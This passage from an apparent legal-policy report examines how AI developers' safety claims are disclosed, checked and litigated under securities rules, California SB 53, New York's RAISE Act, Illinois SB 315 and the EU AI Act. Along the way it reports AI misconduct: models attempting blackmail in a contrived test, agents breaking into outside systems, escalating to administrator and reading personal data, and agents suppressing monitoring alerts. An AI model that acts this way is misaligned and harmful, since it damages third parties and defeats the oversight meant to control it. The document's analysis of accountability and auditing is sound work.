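The party offering the document must also be able to show that it is genuine. A dated copy saved on the day of release is especially useful if the developer has since edited the card. Changes made after an incident are harder to use, because Rule 407 excludes later safety measures as proof of negligence or a defect. OpenAI's new monitoring could not by itself prove that its old monitoring was negligent, but the company's account of the missed alerts might still be admissible.

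Admissible evidence is not always conclusive. The company can explain the statement, correct it or argue that readers misunderstood it.

### Cases about safety claims

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The cars still needed an attentive driver, so anyone who took the names literally could have been in danger. Tesla later stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

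No court or regulator appears to have made a similar finding about a frontier developer's safety claim. The closest proceeding is probably the FTC's investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, which a senior official confirmed on 30 September (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Curi first reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

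The FTC wants marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These would let it compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* lists misleading claims about safety or capabilities among the subjects of the investigation. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC may find no violation.

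On 21 July, OpenAI stated that its benchmarks ran "in a highly isolated environment". This was an express representation, and OpenAI's later report contradicts it, so it was probably misleading, but it is less certain that it was material. The FTC would have to show that the statement, which described internal tests, was likely to affect customers' decisions. It might well have affected the decision of a business that was about to give OpenAI's agents access to its network.

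Two pending lawsuits also involve safety. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before news of the subpoenas. A coalition of advocacy groups has accused Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). That accusation concerns what the companies did and knew, so it does not depend on a false statement. Accurate warnings could support it, because they are evidence that the developers knew of the danger.

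### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic made its registration statement (Form S-1) public on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November. The statement devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

OpenAI has not published its IPO registration statement, which it said in June it had submitted confidentially, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Sam Altman has since ruled out a listing before 2027. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains that SEC rules require OpenAI to publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Earlier in the year, OpenAI gave some private investors a list of risks that included lawsuits over suicides allegedly triggered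 by ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. The antifraud rules also cover documents given to private investors, but the public learns of them only through leaks.

Anthropic's S-1 covers several subjects that system cards normally leave out. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tells investors it has to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. Wang and Soni reviewed the prospectus before its public release and found no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic had separately said that safety work took about 6% of its research computing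 power in a sample week in July.

The S-1 also shows who controls the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, explains that the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. An auditor needs this information to determine who could stop a release.

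On technical subjects, investors get general warnings, and the safety documents often have more specific evidence.

| Subject | Warning in the S-1 | Evidence in Anthropic's safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | People may get round them, and they may be out of date or accidentally disabled | An eleven-month gap in a classifier, disclosed in August |
| Evaluation | Models' awareness of tests is a "significant limitation" on judging their safety | The August risk report lists the same limitation |
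| Internal use | Misaligned models could undermine the company's code and safety research | Tests of how often monitors catch a model doing hidden tasks |
| Self-preservation | Models could behave in ways "resembling blackmail" | In 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one contrived test |

The word "could" in the last row matters because a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas* reports that Anthropic's models have already shown the behaviour described in that row, while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* presents the warning as being about future systems. In 2021, a US appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for relying on general warnings about privacy failures after the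 company had found a flaw that exposed users' data.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 could therefore be evidence against a warning that presented the risk as purely hypothetical. Anthropic's lawyers would probably reply that the card was public, so investors already had the facts. The company also describes real incidents in the S-1. According to Xataka, a configuration error left four models connected to the internet during tests, and they entered other organisations' systems in sessions of up to 34 hours. One model found a password, made itself an administrator and read someone's personal data.

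Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. Both could be right, since most of the 93 pages concern ordinary matters such as chip supplies and regulation.

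On the day of the listing, investors also heard a firmer promise outside the filing. Amodei pledged to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that the systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's prospectus had described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. The two statements are compatible, but an auditor could check the pledge against records of any release that staff wanted to delay. A promise is deceptive if the company did not mean to keep it, and internal messages may be the only evidence of that.

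### AI incidents as securities disclosures

Occasional stock market listings are an unreliable source of safety information. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose making safety disclosure routine, modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. That rule requires a listed company to report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe in its annual report, Form 10-K, how it manages cyber risks.

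Strauss and colleagues want an equivalent 8-K item for AI incidents and a standing 10-K section on AI strategy, governance, risk and dependencies. They want the SEC to issue guidance on what counts as material, with examples such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that affect many customers, and to keep prosecuting exaggerated claims. To reach large private developers, they would reverse the 2012 changes in which Congress raised the shareholder threshold for mandatory public reporting from 500 to 2,000, with exceptions.

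One study collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025, and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as contracts and financial results. This is good evidence that companies use the form to announce AI business far more than AI problems. The study has weaker evidence for its claim that securities class actions over AI claims are rising almost exponentially, since it counts 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025.

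The cybersecurity rule covers threats to a listed company's own systems and information. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July, a listed victim might therefore have to report the break-in, while the developer whose agents carried it out would not. The proposed AI item could close that gap. But the four-day reporting period begins only when the company decides that an incident is material, and OpenAI missed the early signs of the July attack.

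Investors may also not care about an incident that matters a great deal to the public. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $5 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $200 million a year, or 0.01% of that value, and many would reasonably ignore it. Thezvi takes this point to its extreme, arguing that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

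Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, largely accept this limit. They argue that corporate filings should cover the risks of market competition but not runaway superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic warned investors about catastrophic AI anyway, because an incident could also damage its business. The proposal would therefore lead companies to disclose some safety information, but they could still leave out a near miss that harmed nobody and cost them nothing.

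### More careful, or vaguer

Liability gives a company good reason to check a number before publishing it, but it can also encourage the company to publish a vaguer description instead. The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company whose major hack was disclosed in 2020, illustrates both incentives. SolarWinds had published a security statement on its website with specific claims about passwords and access controls, while its staff were discussing serious weaknesses internally. In 2024, a judge let the SEC pursue its fraud claims over that statement. He dismissed the claims over the company's press releases and blog posts, which he considered too general for investors to rely on. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025.

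A lawyer at an AI company could reasonably conclude that "we take safety seriously" is safer to publish than "our classifier blocked 99% of harmful requests". The second statement is much more useful to an auditor, even if it is wrong, because the auditor can test it.

Liability can also lead companies to warn about everything. Xataka points out that each risk Anthropic lists helps protect the company in later lawsuits, and may also help it advertise its caution to customers such as banks. Even if such a list includes every important risk, an auditor may not be able to tell from it which ones the company considers most likely. The cybersecurity rule had a similar effect at first. Some companies reported incidents under the new item before they knew whether the incidents were material, and in 2024 SEC staff asked them to use a different item.

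How liability affects disclosure depends largely on whether a developer can choose to say nothing. A developer that publishes a voluntary system card can reduce its legal risk by removing figures, and Section 5 generally doesn't require it to restore them. Pieces has to describe its products' limitations to hospitals in any case, so it gains less by staying silent. Some newer AI laws both require developers to publish safety information and prohibit false statements in it.

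## What disclosure laws require developers to publish

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety information and penalises them if that information is materially false. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same basic structure. The European Union's AI Act also requires some publication, but most of the documents it requires go only to the regulator. Leaving out information that one of these laws requires may itself be a breach.

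### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the statutory text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Mistral Large 4 probably falls outside the law, because even if Mistral's chips had run at full 16-bit speed for the whole two months of training, they would have performed only about half as many operations as the law's threshold.

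SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged thousands of users to harm themselves in separate conversations would fall outside this definition.

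A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds and tests against them, applies protections, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risk from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This gives outsiders a dated explanation to test when they assess whether a revision is a sensible update or weakens the framework.

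The law leaves the choice of thresholds and protections to the developer, so an auditor would first check whether the framework covers the risks in the statute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An incident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall well below OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says its protections also address many lesser harms. An auditor would want to know which thresholds and tests cover harms that meet SB 53's definition but not OpenAI's.

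A developer may also have more than one framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not automatically violate California law.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue threshold need only give its website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside testers' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains the required information counts as the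 report.

These requirements are much looser than a reporting standard such as STREAM. Developers do not have to report the number of attempts, the elicitation method, the human baseline or the result that would have changed their conclusion. A developer could comply by publishing a few truthful paragraphs, and a detailed system card contains far more than the state can require.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services information that the public does not see. The main item is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models. It is due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. This summary may be the most valuable document the law requires for an auditor, because internal use is one of the subjects on which public documents are weakest.

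All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the July attack on Hugging Face did not. The attack might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI could dispute that the attack met either condition, so an auditor should not assume that a serious, widely reported incident led to a report under SB 53.

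SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike the federal ban on deceptive practices, these rules apply whether or not a statement would affect a customer's decision. They could therefore cover a claim about an internal laboratory, such as OpenAI's statement in July that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment", if a court accepted that the claim concerned catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

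Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whether for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to comply with the company's own framework.

### New York's rewritten law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version differs greatly from the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to align it with SB 53, and she signed the amendments in March 2026.

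The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced its definition of large developers, which was based on computing power, with California's $500 million revenue test. As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Commentary on the 2025 text is therefore out of date on both coverage and penalties.

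Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer will have to publish much the same framework and release reports as in California, but it will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it may eventually require more detail than the statute does.

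### Illinois and the first mandatory audits

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its revenue test, framework and release reports resemble California's, and its penalties match New York's. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The agency may publish a list of the large developers that comply.

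Developers must provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. This could save regulators a good deal of work, given that Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in developers' documents. How much it helps will depend on whether developers use the same fields.

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois duty to publish a framework begins. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 1 January 2028, while other firms say that date applies only to the audits. Illinois bills passed before June normally take effect the following January unless they provide otherwise, which would mean 2027. A developer that publishes nothing in 2027 might be in breach, or the duty might not yet apply, and an auditor would have to check the enacted text to find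 out which.

SB 315's main innovation is requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the framework requirements. This applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the only one of the three states with such an audit requirement. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest.

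The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. These include unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor then assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer substantially complied. The developer has 30 days to post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and to send both to the state, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

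The audit should give outsiders a named party's conclusion based on records the developer did not choose to publish, which no system card offers. But the auditor has to answer only a fairly narrow question, and does not have to certify that any model is safe. A company whose framework contains few firm commitments will pass more easily than one that promised specific tests and deadlines, and the word "substantially" leaves room for lapses. Readers of the first reports in 2028 should therefore read the framework alongside the audit and check how much of the evidence the auditor tested directly.

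### California's bills on auditors

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with those who examine AI systems and do not add to what developers must publish. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a channel for reporting misconduct and limits on conflicts of interest.

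The register would address a weakness in the Illinois approach, since a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. If complaints about auditors went to a state agency, customers could see more than an auditor's own account of its record. SB 813 carries more risk because developers have reason to pay for a certificate that protects them in court, and certifiers might compete for their business by being less demanding.

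CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported in early October 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards, but did not name the bills. An auditor should confirm the status and final wording of SB 813 and AB 1405 in the state's legislative record before relying on either.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

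As of early December 2026, no federal statute has overridden these state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws, but it could not repeal a state law by itself. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI rules. The privacy group EPIC disputes that view (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

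Federal pressure may still change state law without a court ruling. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

The bill most likely to matter is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been reworking the bill to override only state rules less stringent than its own. The Illinois audits would probably survive under that version, though this would depend on how stringency is judged.

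Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models* explains that an executive order of 2 June 2026 allows developers of certain models to give the federal government access before release but does not require them to.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules apply to many more developers. They cover general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and have no revenue threshold. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's threshold.

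Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires a developer to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on its model, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The technical documentation covers the model's parameter count, training process, data sources and computing power used. Developers therefore already record most of what outsiders have to estimate from papers and chip counts, but they give it to the AI Office only on request. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

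Article 53 requires every developer to publish only one document, a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. The developer lists large public datasets by name, states whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data, and describes what its web crawlers collected. It also has to list the websites it took the most content from, generally the top 10% of domain names. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

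This is more than the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reveal, since neither card names the model's datasets. An auditor could use the list of websites to see whether a model learned from medical forums or sites with leaked test questions. The template is much less helpful on quantity. For text, the developer only has to choose a range, and the highest is more than 10 trillion tokens. Mistral Large 4 would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 32 trillion tokens, so choosing the highest range would not show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

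Once a model passes the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It does not require the developer to publish the results.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. In some circumstances, a developer may send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days.

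The Model Report contains much of the information that auditors find missing from system cards. The developer must justify accepting the remaining risk, state its safety margins and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it elicited the model's abilities and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can use these to tell whether a low score came from refusals, poor prompting or lack of ability.

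Signatories to the Code agree to publish only summarised versions of their framework and Model Report, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive material but should describe the results of the risk assessment and the protections in general terms. Because the commitment is conditional, a developer that publishes no summary does not clearly breach the Code, but an auditor can still ask why it thought publication unnecessary.

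### The regimes compared

The table lists the duties of large developers under the three state laws. For the EU, it separates duties that apply to all general-purpose models from those that apply only to models with systemic risk.

| Law | Who is covered | What the public receives | What goes to an authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Framework; transparency report at each release | Summaries of internal-use risk; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
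| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Summaries of internal-use risk; incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Risk assessments; incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
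| EU AI Act, Article 53, since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Summarised framework and Model Report, where necessary | Full framework and Model Report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As under Article 53 |

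For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, while a first violation in New York would cost at most $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue. The state penalty alone is unlikely to make a company that size delay a profitable release, though fines for several violations could add up, and the company might lose far more in business if it were publicly found to have lied about safety.

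The state laws are stronger in one respect, because they penalise certain false statements to the public. The EU fine for misleading information applies to what a developer tells the Commission in response to a request, so a false claim on a European launch page would usually fall under consumer law.

### From a public document to an inquiry

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other means, including source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from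 the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts.

The power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office issued its first binding requests for information that month. A request does not mean the office has found that the developer broke the law.

Suppose a developer reports in a research paper that its new model has 200 billion active parameters and, in its public summary, ticks the box for more than 10 trillion training tokens. If the model processed each token at least once, its training took more than 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. If the model is missing from the Commission's published list of models with systemic risk, someone should ask why. A company that builds on the model has the right to file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office. Other outsiders do not have that right, but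 they can publish the calculation or take it to the scientific panel. The AI Office can then request the exact figure, which the developer should already have on file.

In the United States, state attorneys general have broader investigative powers that do not depend on the new AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, while his office also monitored the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

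The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments with the warning signs OpenAI missed before the attack. It also draws on OpenAI's later publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that one of these disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

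The complaint shows that an inquiry can obtain information a developer hasn't published, but can also stall. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, including some cases less serious than a cyberattack. But Bonta alleges the company otherwise answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

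Bonta based the two claims on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, far below the maximum under SB 53, but he also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

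### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI announced in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High-rated model until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

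To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and used classifiers to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework also called for safeguards to prevent the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have these in place before deployment, and had therefore broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding.

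In its defence, OpenAI pointed to another passage in the system card, where it had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a High cybersecurity rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that OpenAI's internal experts had confirmed this. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

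Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. This criticism is fair whichever reading is correct. Outsiders have no chance to object to a condition that first appears in the release document, and an auditor who had read only the framework might have applied a stricter test than OpenAI did. If the passage in the card changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the change and justify it.

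The evidence on autonomy is also weaker than OpenAI's answer suggests. The company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also seems to have treated its two uncertainties differently. It could not establish that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was. It could not measure autonomy conclusively either, but it relied on proxy tests to conclude that the model lacked autonomy. Applying the same caution to both would have triggered the disputed safeguards even on OpenAI's reading.

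None of this proves a violation. A court might find OpenAI's reading of its framework reasonable, and the proxy tests may have been good. SB 53's good-faith exception covers false or misleading statements, so it could protect what OpenAI wrote in the system card, but it does not cover the duty to comply with the framework.

An investigator could resolve much of the dispute with a few internal records. Drafts of the framework might show whether its writers intended the autonomy condition, and decisions about earlier models might show whether staff had applied it before. The Safety Advisory Group's papers should contain the proxy results and any disagreement about them. The dates matter most, because OpenAI's account would be much harder to believe if its staff adopted the narrower reading only after the cybersecurity rating threatened to delay the release.

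The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty appears to have followed by early December 2026. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, follow it and be honest about it. The law does not require anyone to respond publicly when outsiders allege that a company has failed to do so. From 2028, the Illinois law will require an auditor with access to the unredacted records to report whether the company substantially complied, and a redacted version of that report to be made public within 30 days.

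## Trade secrets, redactions and confidential access

Developers usually justify redacting or withholding information by saying that competitors could copy it or that attackers could use it. The strength of either reason depends on the information and on who would receive it.

### What makes information a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business, technical and scientific information on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same test. The information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is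 secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Trade secrets, unlike patents, don't go through examination or registration, so a developer can call almost anything a trade secret until someone challenges the claim. An auditor can treat the claim as unverified and ask what the company did to protect the information and which competitor would benefit from it. Both laws generally allow people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. An auditor who finds a classifier's weak points by testing the public service has therefore not stolen a trade secret, though the terms of use may forbid the testing.

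A trade secret loses its protection when it is published, because it is then generally known, but not when it is shared with someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how the company protects information about its training data. Employees sign confidentiality terms and can use only the datasets they need, for only as long as a project requires. xAI offers these measures as proof that the information is still secret even though its engineers work with it. An auditor could accept the same terms, so trade secret law is a good reason not to publish information but a weak reason to withhold it from an auditor.

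The law also makes exceptions for reporting wrongdoing. In the United States, people are immune from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The EU directive protects people who reveal misconduct in order to protect the general public interest.

### Competitors and attackers

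Commercial and security reasons for secrecy often appear together in a developer's explanation, but they call for different treatment.

| Information | Who could misuse it | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Names and proportions of training datasets | Competitors | Types of source and approximate size |
| The score at which a classifier blocks a request | Attackers | Error rates for broad categories |
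| Full transcripts of biological weapons tests | Attackers | Scores, methods and uncertainty |
| Prompts used to train refusals | Both | The number of prompts and their topics |
| A failed safety test | Usually neither | The result, without the method of attack |

An auditor can ask when the reason for each redaction will end. A trade secret loses its value once competitors find the same method, and a flaw in a safeguard stops being dangerous once the developer fixes it. If a developer removed a description of a flaw in March and fixed the flaw in May, it may have no security reason to withhold the description in June.

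*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes damage to a company's reputation among the security risks of giving testers more access. Embarrassment does not endanger the public or make a bad test result a trade secret, though it may well make a company reluctant to give that access.

### Who decides what to redact

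Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

An auditor can use these descriptions of redacted passages as a list of what to request. From "Two paragraphs on when the classifier blocks biology questions, removed because attackers could stay just below the limit", the auditor knows exactly what to ask for, and the developer has revealed nothing dangerous. A note that said only "Removed for confidentiality" would be little help.

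The main weakness is that the developer makes the redactions itself. SB 53 doesn't require an official to approve them or the developer to file the full text with the state. The attorney general could argue that a redaction was unnecessary, but would probably first need a reason to suspect that it was.

Even a justified redaction can make a document misleading. Suppose a developer's classifier blocked 99% of harmful requests in English and 71% in other languages, and the developer removes the second figure and the words "in English". The redaction has a genuine security reason, because attackers who saw the 71% figure would know to switch languages. But readers would think the classifier blocked 99% of all harmful requests. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The developer could avoid the problem by adding that the classifier did much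 worse on some kinds of request.

The redaction rule in New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's. The original act let the attorney general request a copy of a developer's safety protocol with redactions only where federal law required them. Anyone relying on that power would need to confirm that the amendments kept it.

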